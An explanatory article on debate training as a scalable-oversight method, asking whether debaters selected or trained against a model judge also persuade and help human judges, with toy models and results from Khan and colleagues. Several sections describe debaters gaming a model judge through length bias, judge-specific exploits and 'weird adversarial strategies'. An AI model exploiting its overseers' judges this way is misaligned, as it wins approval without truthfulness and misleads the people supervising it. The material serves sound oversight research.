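# Transfer of persuasiveness from model judges to human judges in debate training

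## What is debate training, and why is the judge usually a model?

Debate training is a way to train a language model on questions whose answers its trainers cannot easily check. Two copies of the model argue for different answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a side, and the copy on that side earns the reward. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and intended the judge to be a person, but in training experiments since then the judge has usually been another language model.

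### The debate game

In the game described in the 2018 proposal, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads everything and decides who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Because the debaters are copies of one model, an arrangement called self-play, the model faces a stronger opponent each time it improves. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate.

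Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of objections to a point they can assess for themselves, without ever seeing a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

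Whether this works depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question. If it is, a lying debater will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, and a model that trains for long enough should settle on telling the truth as convincingly as it can. They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge with limited computing power who checks a single proposed answer can handle the problems in a class called NP. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters argue over many rounds, it can handle the problems in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge whose last small check is always right. People and language models both fall short of that, possibly in different ways.

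The proposal called for a human judge because it aimed to align a model's behaviour with human goals, so the reward had to depend on human judgement at some point. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman also treated human supervision as the source of trust when describing his debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic.

Irving and colleagues expected to run short of human time, so they suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They reasoned that judging should be easier than debating, so the predictor could be weaker than the debaters, and researchers could check it by showing the same debate to the predictor and to a person. Their first experiment involved no people. Two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image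 classifier, which had to decide between the digits they claimed. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters picked the six pixels.

### A story the judge cannot read

A test of debate needs debaters with some advantage over the judge and a correct answer that the experimenters can look up. In 2018 few systems were better than people at the tasks that mattered, so Irving and colleagues proposed creating the advantage artificially by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues built the version that much later work copied.

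The experimenters took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. They used science fiction stories, about 28,000 characters long on average, and questions from the hard part of the set, which most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. They kept two of the four listed answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned each debater one to defend. Unlike the 2018 game, in which debaters choose their own answers, this setup guarantees that one side is wrong. The experimenters can therefore measure judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the transcript, but not the story, and general knowledge helps little with invented plots. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer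 a 45% to 55% chance of being correct, which means the judge was guessing.

A judge in that position needs reliable evidence, and quotations provide it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software verified as exact and highlighted. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), gave model debaters a similar tool. It compares whatever a debater marks as a quotation with the text, and labels it verified if it matches exactly and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right.

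Khan and colleagues found that their model judge became less accurate when they removed the quotations, and more accurate when they kept the quotations but removed the argument around them. In this setup, the argument around the quotations therefore helps the wrong side on balance.

A "verified" label on a quotation confirms only that the wording is accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater quotes a character who looks forward to having all the babies she wants, as proof that the family are missionaries settling new planets. The other quotes a grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars, as proof that they are travelling for money. The judge must choose between these readings without seeing the pages between the two quotations.

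### Consultancy, and a first result with people

Judge accuracy in debate means little without a baseline, so Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Consultancy stands in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly with the reward model. If people cannot tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, the training rewards answers for sounding right. Consultancy recreates this problem by having a non-expert judge rely on a single expert who may be misleading them. It is harsher than RLHF because the consultant is told to defend the wrong answer half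 the time, which ordinary assistants are not, and Michael and colleagues call it a worst-case variant. A win for debate over consultancy is therefore evidence that an opponent helps the judge, but weaker evidence that debate would beat RLHF as companies practise it.

In their main experiment, people filled every role, and 12 of the 19 participants were undergraduates from the New York University debate team. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. Two earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 had found no significant benefit from debate on QuALITY questions, but judges in those studies could skim the story for 90 seconds, and the debates allowed at most one refutation.

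The 10-point gap is encouraging but not especially firm. It is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the calculation treats sessions as independent even though many shared a story or even a question. The consultancy condition also started only in June, four months into data collection.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, too close to tell apart. The 2023 version of GPT-4 was not very good at either role. It quoted the story less than half as densely as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. But nobody had trained GPT-4 to win debates, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have improved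 its performance.

### Why a model takes the judge's seat

Later experiments did optimise the debaters for persuasiveness, which is how often a judge picks the side they argue for, whether or not that side is correct. The methods differ in how strongly they optimise for persuading the judge.

Best-of-N is the mildest method because it leaves the debater's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. The debater writes N candidate arguments, a second model called the preference model scores how persuasive each would be, and only the highest-scoring argument enters the debate. It can therefore only find the best argument the debater was already likely to write.

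Preference learning changes the debater's weights. Arnesen and colleagues had their debater write two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. The reward r for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training then made the speech with the higher reward more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Their version also accounted for the size of the difference in reward by setting the target probability of preferring the first speech to σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ is a constant, which they set to 7 for debate. If the expected confidence is 80% for the first speech and 60% for the second, the target is about 80%. If the two rewards are equal, it is 50%.

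In reinforcement learning, the debater produces new arguments throughout training, and each weight update uses the judge's verdicts on them. Whatever happens to win the judge's votes becomes more common in the next batch, where the judge can reward it again. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems, with the same model writing solutions and attacking them. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The order of strength here is approximate because it depends heavily on the size of N and the length of the training run.

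All of these methods consume judgements at a rate that people cannot match. Best-of-16 in a three-round debate means 96 candidate arguments to score before anyone has judged the debate itself. Arnesen and colleagues trained in two iterations, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches. Their sampling scheme needs four verdicts for every three pairs, so the whole run took about 20,000 verdicts, and it was a small one, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khan and colleagues, in a large study by the standards of this field, collected 6,476 human judgements and paid for more than a thousand hours of annotators' time, or upwards of nine minutes a judgement. At that pace 20,000 verdicts would take some 3,000 hours. (This is a rough figure, because the debates in the two studies differ in length.)

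Even with enough money, a training run would have to wait for human judges, because the arguments a model writes next depend on the verdicts it has just received. Michael and colleagues took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 debates and consultancies, and nearly a year counting the pilots. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and often offline, meaning that people supply them before training rather than during it. Model judges answer at once, but the paper describes machine labels as brittle.

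There is another reason to use model judges besides saving money. Kenton and colleagues think it natural that developers will use each generation of models to judge the next, and they imitated this by choosing a judge weaker than the model in training. On that view, the model judge is no longer a stand-in for a human one, though people will still read what the trained model writes.

When a model judge stands in for people, researchers have to assume that it is a fair substitute. Bowman explicitly states in slides from 2023 that language models are likely a good proxy for human judges during training. The slides also present early results from Anthropic, where researchers were optimising debaters against a fine-tuned version of the company's Claude 2 model and had not yet used human judges in those experiments.

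Michael and colleagues had a more careful plan, in which skilled people would judge many debates and their verdicts would train a model judge for debaters to train against. People would keep judging new debates as the debaters improved, so that the model judge could be corrected before the debaters learned to exploit it. The later training runs left out this continued human judging. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts from earlier studies, but never on transcripts from the debaters they were optimising, and Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen throughout. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael said that models were not yet very good at judging and that making debate work would probably take a lot of people in the loop.

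When a debater gets better at persuading the model judge it trained against, does it also get better at persuading people?

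## What would it mean for persuasiveness to carry over, and how could one tell?

Debate training could carry over to human judges in two ways. The trained debater might win people over more often, whichever answer it defends, or people who read its debates might pick the correct answer more often. Training rewards only persuasiveness, but the purpose of debate is accurate judgments. If only persuasiveness transferred, it would do no good, because the debater would become better at persuading people of false answers as well as true ones.

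### Win rates and Elo ratings

Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness without needing to know which answers are correct. Debater D₁ defends one answer to each question in a set, D₂ defends the other, and judge J picks between them. Some answers are easier to defend, so the debaters then swap sides and argue every question again. The win rate of D₁ is the average over both assignments:

ω̄(D₁, D₂, J) = ½ × (share D₁ wins before the swap + share D₁ wins after it)

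Debater D₁ is more persuasive than debater D₂ to judge J if D₁ wins more than half of their debates when J is the judge. The same debater can have a different win rate with a different judge, so a claim about persuasiveness has to specify the judge.

A tournament of 20 debaters has 190 possible pairings. Khan and colleagues ran only some of them and summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each debater gets a rating E, and the ratings are the numbers that best reproduce the observed win rates through this formula:

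ω̄(D₁, D₂, J) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a win rate of 50%. A debater rated 100 points higher than an opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher wins 76%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so researchers can set any one debater's rating to zero.

When the correct answers are known, the same formula can give each debater two ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. In debates between two copies of the same model, judge accuracy is how often the copy defending the correct answer wins, so it depends only on the gap between these two ratings.

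Persuasiveness and accuracy can diverge. Suppose the judges are people, and two training runs start from the same debater.

| Debater | Rating with the correct answer | Rating with the wrong answer | Win rate against the original | Judge accuracy when copies debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 50% | 64% |
| After run A | 300 | 200 | 74% | 64% |
| After run B | 150 | −50 | 50% | 76% |

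Run A made the debater much more persuasive to people but did not make their judgments more accurate, because each copy of the debater faced an opponent that had improved just as much. Run B did not change overall persuasiveness but made people more accurate. That could happen if a debater learned to concede when it had the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, and they had to choose questions and adjust prompts to reduce this.

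When a model debates a copy of itself, its win rate averaged over both sides is always 50%, before and after training, because one copy wins whenever the other loses. Human verdicts on these debates can show whether the judges' accuracy improved, but not whether the debater became more persuasive. Testing persuasiveness requires people to judge the trained debater against an untrained one, or to judge each of them without an opponent.

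### What consultancy can measure

In consultancy nothing cancels a gain in persuasiveness, because no opponent improves alongside the consultant. Let c be how often the judge sides with a consultant defending the correct answer, and w how often the judge sides with one defending the wrong answer. If each case is equally common, then:

persuasiveness = (c + w) / 2

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

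Suppose a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, and the judge believes it 80% of the time when its answer is correct and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Its persuasiveness is then 60%, and the judge's accuracy is 70%. If training raises those two rates to 85% and 65%, persuasiveness rises to 75% and accuracy falls to 60%. If the judge always believed the consultant, persuasiveness would be 100% and accuracy 50%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found that stronger best-of-N selection made consultants relatively more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers, so accuracy fell. They suggest that ordinary assistant training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

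Consultancy has drawbacks as a test of transfer. A trick that fools a person who hears one side might fail once an opponent points it out, so the results may not hold for debate. The judge also usually asks questions, so a person and a model judging the same consultant read different conversations. Khan and colleagues avoided this in one condition by having GPT-4-Turbo ask the questions and a person judge the finished transcript. With a fixed transcript, researchers can collect human and model verdicts on the same text.

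It also matters which judge scores the result. Commenting on early debate experiments at Anthropic, the forum user phone.spinning asked whether a rise in Elo with larger N, the number of arguments sampled, was more than a sanity check, since the same judge selected the best argument and chose the winner. It is little more than that, because picking a judge's favorite from a larger sample should raise that judge's approval whether the argument is sound or exploits a quirk. Evidence of transfer has to come from a held-out judge, whose verdicts played no part in the selection.

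A gain can also be smaller with people because they judge less reliably, even if the debater has learned no tricks that work only on the model judge. Suppose a trained debater beats the original 76% of the time with the model judge, a lead of 200 Elo points. Suppose human judges would respond to the arguments in exactly the same way, except that in half the debates they can't follow the argument and guess. The win rate with people would be 63%, a lead of only about 92 points. Khan and colleagues saw something similar between models. The same debaters' ratings covered a wider range with stronger judges than with weaker ones. A gain is easier to interpret if the researchers also know how far apart the same judges rate debaters that differ in ordinary skill.

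### How much should best-of-N carry over?

A toy model gives a rough idea, though its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose a debater writes many drafts of an argument for the same side of the same question. Each draft has a model score, for how strongly it moves the model judge, and a human score, for how strongly it would move a typical person. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from the debater's average and are jointly normal with correlation r, then the human score is r times the model score, plus noise unrelated to the model score.

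Best-of-N keeps the draft with the highest model score. The selection ignores the noise, which therefore averages out to zero, and what remains is:

expected gain in human score = r × (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

The expected maximum is about 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. With r = 0.5 and N = 16, the human score rises by about 0.88 standard deviations on average. A draft with those average scores would be at about the 96th percentile of the debater's drafts by the model judge's scores and the 81st by human scores.

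In this model, the gain in the human score is always the fraction r of the gain in the model judge's score. If r is positive, selecting from more drafts never lowers the human score, but the returns shrink quickly. Going from 16 drafts to 64 adds only about 0.29. The relevant correlation is among drafts for the same side of the same question. Two judges could agree on most verdicts because many questions are easy, and still disagree about which of 16 drafts is best.

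The toy model also treats a draft's persuasive force as fixed, whatever the opponent writes. Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* proposes letting a model choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. Akbir Khan objected in a reply that appears on the page *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*, disputing the idea that arguments have convincingness scores independent of the judge and the format. Roger accepted that interactions between arguments often matter, and that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very capable models. But Roger thought it an empirical question when they start to matter, and for which tasks. So a value of r measured in consultancy need not hold in debate.

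### Where stronger training can break the link

The chance that best-of-N selects any particular argument is at most N times the chance that the debater writes it in a single draft. Suppose the debater in the illustration also writes, once in a million drafts, an argument that scores 10 standard deviations above average with the model judge but exactly average with people. Best-of-16 would select it at most 16 times in a million, so the average gain in persuasiveness to people would still be about 0.88.

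Reinforcement learning has no such limit, even with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the usual form of that penalty, the best possible outcome of training is a debater that writes each argument with a probability proportional to:

(original probability) × exp(λ × model score)

A weaker penalty means a larger λ. Without the freak argument, λ = 1.77 has the same average effect as best-of-16, a gain of 1.77 with the model judge and 0.88 with people. With the freak argument included, its weight increases by a factor of e^17.7, or nearly 50 million, and the debater writes it about 91% of the time. The average model score rises above 9, while the gain with people falls to about 0.08.

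These numbers exaggerate the danger in some ways. A judge's confidence can't go above 100%, so a real exploit has less room to outscore a good argument. An argument also has to appear in training before it can be rewarded, and 20,000 drafts would have only about a 2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million argument. But training can reach the extreme version gradually, because milder versions of the same trick are probably more common, and rewarding those makes more extreme versions likelier in the next batch.

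The same problem arises whenever a learned score stands in for human judgement. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a thread of short forum posts, explains it for reward models. A reward model with a low average error is guaranteed to match people's ratings well only where its training data are dense. Reinforcement learning can lead the model being trained to produce text outside that region, such as gibberish that the reward model rates highly and people rate poorly.

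For their main results, Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without changing their weights, using methods such as best-of-N sampling. When they presented the work on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, one reader had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the debaters had been trained against the judge, and thought the results would generalise much less far without such training. Khan disagreed, calling best-of-N "a really good approximation" of what happens under fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. His co-author Dan Valentine thought it a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts" of reinforcement learning, but added that actual training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider spread of Elo ratings.

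In the toy model, both are right as long as the two scores move together, because selection and training then produce the same gain with human judges. The gains differ once training reaches arguments on which the scores diverge, so Valentine's qualification is the important one for transfer. A good result with best-of-16 is evidence about arguments the debater was already fairly likely to write, but only weak evidence about what it would write after thousands of updates.

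Changing the weights doesn't cause the trouble. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) fine-tunes a model to imitate its own best-of-N output, so that one draft gives a similar result to choosing from N. The training minimises the backward KL divergence, a measure of distance that heavily penalises the model for writing things that best-of-N would almost never select. A debater that learned this imitation well would mostly avoid writing such things. Ordinary debate training optimises for the judge's approval instead, and how far it pushes the debater depends on the penalty and the length of the run.

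### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

Language models learned from text that people wrote, including many arguments and people's reactions to them, so a model judge has probably picked up something of what people find convincing. In story debates, people and models also have a shared reason to value reliable quotations. Khan and colleagues found that debaters used more verified quotations, on average, after best-of-N selection or a round of critique and revision. That change should help persuade any judge who can't read the story.

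Developers can bring a model judge closer to people by tuning it on human verdicts, but tuning it on correct answers could make it more accurate without making it a better guide to what persuades people. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training it to output the correct answer made it more accurate, while training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. A developer who cares only about accuracy would therefore train on the correct answers, which would not specifically teach the judge to make the mistakes people make.

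The argument for transfer that is specific to debate is that an opponent can expose a trick, so bad arguments should be less effective than they are in consultancy. Valentine reported a result that fits this but was left out of the paper. The paper's GPT-4 judge, when run on the transcripts from Michael and colleagues, agreed with the human judges much more in debate than in consultancy. But the debaters in those transcripts were people who had not practised against GPT-4.

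An opponent is less help when the judge has a weakness unrelated to an argument's content. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, favoured longer arguments, and they imposed strict word limits to control for this. Without a limit, a debater could complain about an opponent's length, but it might do better to write at length too. If both copies do that in self-play, the advantage cancels out and the verdicts may look normal, which can hide the shift towards longer arguments that people may not want to read.

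A model judge with fixed weights also gives a debater unlimited practice against the same weaknesses, because a rhetorical move that works on it will work just as well after a thousand debates. A person who sees the same move in 50 debates may start to discount it, and a panel of people won't all have the same blind spots.

Another reader asked what would happen if people debated in front of a GPT-4 judge, which would resemble a future in which capable models debate in front of people whose weaknesses they understand. Valentine thought that human debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try "a lot of weird adversarial strategies", and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Valentine did not think this would count much against debate, because "current LLMs are just very vulnerable to weird attacks compared to humans."

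That is a fair defence of debate with human judges, but it counts against training debaters on model judges. If models are much easier to fool than people, a debater trained against a model can win in many ways that would fail with a person. The comment was about GPT-4-generation judges. Stronger judges may have fewer such weaknesses, but stronger debaters are also better able to find the ones that remain.

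Different language models may also share weaknesses, since they learn from similar text by similar methods. A debater that exploited a shared weakness would stay more persuasive with held-out model judges, and only tests with human judges would show that this gain didn't carry over to people.

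## Did debaters selected by a model judge also persuade people?

They did, to some extent. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to select persuasive arguments, then showed the resulting debates to people in experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. The debater that model judges rated highest was also clearly more persuasive to people than two lower-rated ones. But people found those two about equally persuasive, although model judges had rated them far apart. None of the experiments compared the same debater with and without best-of-N selection.

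### Twenty debaters, one selector

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 by varying how much selection and revision went into each argument. Seven of the debaters used GPT-4-Turbo. One of these was the plain model (best-of-1, with no selection), four kept the best of 4, 8, 16 or 32 drafts, and two revised their arguments in response to criticism.

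Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, the preference model, scored each draft after reading the debate so far but not the story. The two debaters write simultaneously in each round, so the researchers used a dummy reply in place of the opponent's unseen argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The score was the log probability that the preference model then assigned to the debater's answer.

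The paper gives an example with two drafts about a man who poses as an alien to get a job. Their scores correspond to win probabilities of about 99.98% and 95%. Both drafts were almost certain to win against such a weak opponent, so the choice depended on which had the smaller chance of losing. Scores varied more among drafts for wrong answers than for correct ones. The researchers infer that a debater with the wrong answer has many poor arguments to choose from, and that best-of-N discards them.

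In critique-and-refinement, a critic that could read the story wrote several critiques of an argument, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the argument. This made debaters more persuasive than the plain model, but less persuasive than best-of-N did. Best-of-N stopped helping GPT-4-Turbo beyond 16 drafts, possibly because the researchers had made the sampling more random for the 32-draft version.

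The 20 debaters then met in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the same model that selected their arguments. Each debater faced four opponents, mostly ones with similar records, and each match covered 291 questions, with the debaters arguing both sides of each. By GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, debaters with higher overall ratings also had a larger advantage when defending the correct answer. When copies of one debater argued against each other on 400 new questions, GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate if the debater had a higher rating.

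### The same debates with other model judges

Khan and colleagues had the tournament transcripts judged again by two held-out judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had taken no part in the selection. The table gives the first-named debater's win rate in five of the 40 matches.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-1 | 77% | 73% | 64% |
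| Claude 2.1: best-of-4 against best-of-1 | 60% | 59% | 55% |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87% | 79% | 71% |
| Plain GPT-4-Turbo against plain Claude 2.1 | 58% | 61% | 58% |

When GPT-4-Turbo chose from 16 drafts by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the debater gained about 214 Elo points over its plain version with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 171 with Claude 2.1 and 102 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. About four fifths of the gain therefore carried over to Claude 2.1 and about half to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the two held-out judges.

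Part of the shortfall probably reflects GPT-3.5-Turbo's weakness as a judge rather than tricks that work only on GPT-4-Turbo. Claude 2.1's lead over plain GPT-3.5-Turbo shrank by a similar proportion, and much of that lead presumably came from ordinary skill. But plain GPT-4-Turbo's lead over plain Claude 2.1 hardly changed when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged it. That was the only match in the tournament without any selection or revision, and one match can't show how much of the shortfall comes from noisy judging and how much from differences in which arguments persuade each judge.

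The rankings also suggest that judges may differ in which arguments persuade them. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues think it ranked lower with the last two judges because a different model had selected its arguments. They saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model as themselves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which later compared debaters with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge, does raise such favouritism as a possible explanation for some of its results.

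The link between persuasiveness and accuracy transferred better. All three judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, so the benefit wasn't limited to the model that selected them.

Khan and colleagues also repeated the selection with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo did the selecting, and it rose less clearly with debater strength. The researchers attribute this to the two models being persuaded by different arguments.

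A person who reads arguments selected by GPT-4-Turbo is in a similar position, which is a reason to expect smaller gains with people. But GPT-4-Base may have been a bad selector. When the researchers tried to use it to measure confidence in a verdict, it always predicted the answer labeled A. The researchers also plotted the new results against the debaters' old ratings, without checking how persuasive the newly selected arguments were.

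### People judge the strongest debater

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers as judges, at $35 an hour, through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral. They trained the judges for a week on easy questions, showing them the correct answer after each verdict. In the second week they withheld the answers and dropped nine people whose verdicts often differed from the consensus or whose written explanations were poor. They did not filter by accuracy because people overseeing a more knowledgeable model would have no answer key. The remaining 21 judges were careful and tended to agree with one another, so a debater might find the general public easier to fool.

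The main test began on 20 December 2023. Every debater and consultant used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. Each judge received 47 questions about stories they hadn't read, and the judges gave 953 verdicts in total. In some sessions the judge read a finished transcript, and in others the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. The software generated a new transcript for every session, so no two judges read the same debate, even on the same question.

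| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People were more accurate than the model judge under every condition. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy by a statistically significant margin, both with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and with live questioning (p = 0.048). Questioning the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers. The 60% figure is less comparable with the others because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions in January.

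In consultancy, the model judge was 54% accurate, which means consultants persuaded it only 8 percentage points more often when they were right than when they were wrong. For human judges, the difference was 56 points.

When consultants used the arguments GPT-4-Turbo had picked as the most convincing of 16, a model judge couldn't tell which consultants were arguing for the right answer, but people were much better at it. Some of the persuasiveness that selection added may have worked only on models, or the model judge may believe almost any consultant, even without selection. Human judges' accuracy varied widely against consultants arguing for the wrong answer, and much less in debates.

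The main test can't distinguish these explanations because every debater and consultant in it used best-of-16. The 88% accuracy in debate therefore can't show whether selection helped people, hurt them or made no difference. The debates also can't show how persuasive the debater was, because it only faced a copy of itself.

### Earlier batches with less selection

The amount of selection did vary in seven smaller batches, which Khan and colleagues ran while refining the experiment. The table includes the main test for comparison.

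| Start date (2023) | Questions | Verdicts | Selection and revision | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 32 | 567 | None | An earlier GPT-4 model |
| 15 November | 16 | 152 | Best-of-4 | First use of GPT-4-Turbo as debater |
| 16 November | 16 | 170 | Best-of-4 | Prompt encouraging more conflict |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | Best-of-1, 8 critiques | No consultancies |
| 30 November | 32 | 578 | Best-of-4 | New prompts, two argument lengths |
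| 7 December | 16 | 318 | Best-of-4, 8 critiques | Equal word limits for debate and consultancy |
| 12 December | 16 | 241 | Best-of-4, 6 critiques for debaters; best-of-16 for consultants | Live questioning only |
| 20 December | 47 | 953 | Best-of-16 | Main test |

In debates with finished transcripts, people's accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across the batches. It was already in that range with GPT-4 and no selection, and it was 88% in the main test, which used the heaviest selection. Selecting more persuasive arguments seems to have done little to improve human accuracy.

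The comparison is too crude to rule out a moderate effect, though. A person can't judge the same question afresh, so every batch needed new questions, and some sets were probably harder than others. The debater's base model, its prompts and the word limits also changed. The smallest batch has 152 verdicts, perhaps half of them on debates, which would give a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points around an accuracy of 89% if the verdicts were independent. The real error is larger because the batch had only 16 questions and verdicts on the same question aren't independent, so chance alone could produce most of the range.

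There may also have been little room for improvement. In the QuALITY paper, people who could read the story answered 89% of the hard questions correctly. Khan and colleagues expected a higher figure for their own questions, because they kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Even so, judges who couldn't read the story were already doing well before selection began.

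A more basic limitation of the batches as evidence on transfer is that they don't vary the amount of selection by GPT-4-Turbo, which didn't become the selector until the main test. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a weaker OpenAI model, chose the arguments in the second batch, and GPT-4-Base took over in the fifth.

### Two weaker debaters

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues asked the panel to judge debates and consultancies by two debaters that had done worse in the tournament, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments for both, as it had in the main test. This comes closest to directly testing whether model judges' ratings predict what persuades people.

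Across the three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had an Elo rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60, with plain Claude 2.1 set at zero. Under these ratings, GPT-4-Turbo should beat best-of-4 Claude 59% of the time, and best-of-4 Claude should beat GPT-3.5-Turbo 69% of the time. If people responded to arguments as the models did, Claude's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo should have been larger than GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Claude.

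The researchers did not run these matches with human judges. They inferred persuasiveness from consultancy, by comparing the judges' accuracy when the consultant had the correct answer with their accuracy when it had the wrong one. This measure is sound because the gap grows as people believe the consultant more often, whichever answer it defends. If judges side with a consultant at rate c when it is right and w when it is wrong, the gap is c + w − 1, which is twice the persuasiveness (the average of c and w) minus one.

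The gap was much larger for GPT-4-Turbo than for either of the other debaters, so people found the top-rated debater the most persuasive. They were also less accurate when judging debates between copies of either weaker debater than in any batch with GPT-4 debaters. At this coarse level, the model judges' ratings predicted both how persuasive people found a debater and how accurately people judged its debates.

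That is the study's best evidence that model and human judges agree, but it is weak evidence about the effect of selection. GPT-4-Turbo was more capable than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Khan and colleagues found that the base model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness in the tournament. GPT-4-Turbo might have beaten the two weaker debaters just as clearly without selection.

Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo got very similar results with people, although their ratings were more than twice as far apart as those of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues conclude that human judges would rank debaters differently from model judges, and that people and models therefore differ in what persuades them. They may well be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

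The first problem is that it was small, with 519 verdicts on 32 questions that the earlier batches had not used. If these were split evenly between the two debaters and between debate and consultancy, each consultant received about 130 verdicts, half of them on wrong answers. The difference in persuasiveness between the two consultants would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a real difference of 10 points could easily have escaped notice.

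The setup may also have helped GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the finished consultancy transcripts that people judged, a copy of each consultant's own model had asked the questions, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was questioned by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A weaker questioner might let a consultant avoid awkward evidence and so look more persuasive. The ratings, moreover, came from debates, and a model that is poor at rebuttal could lose many of them and still do reasonably well without an opponent.

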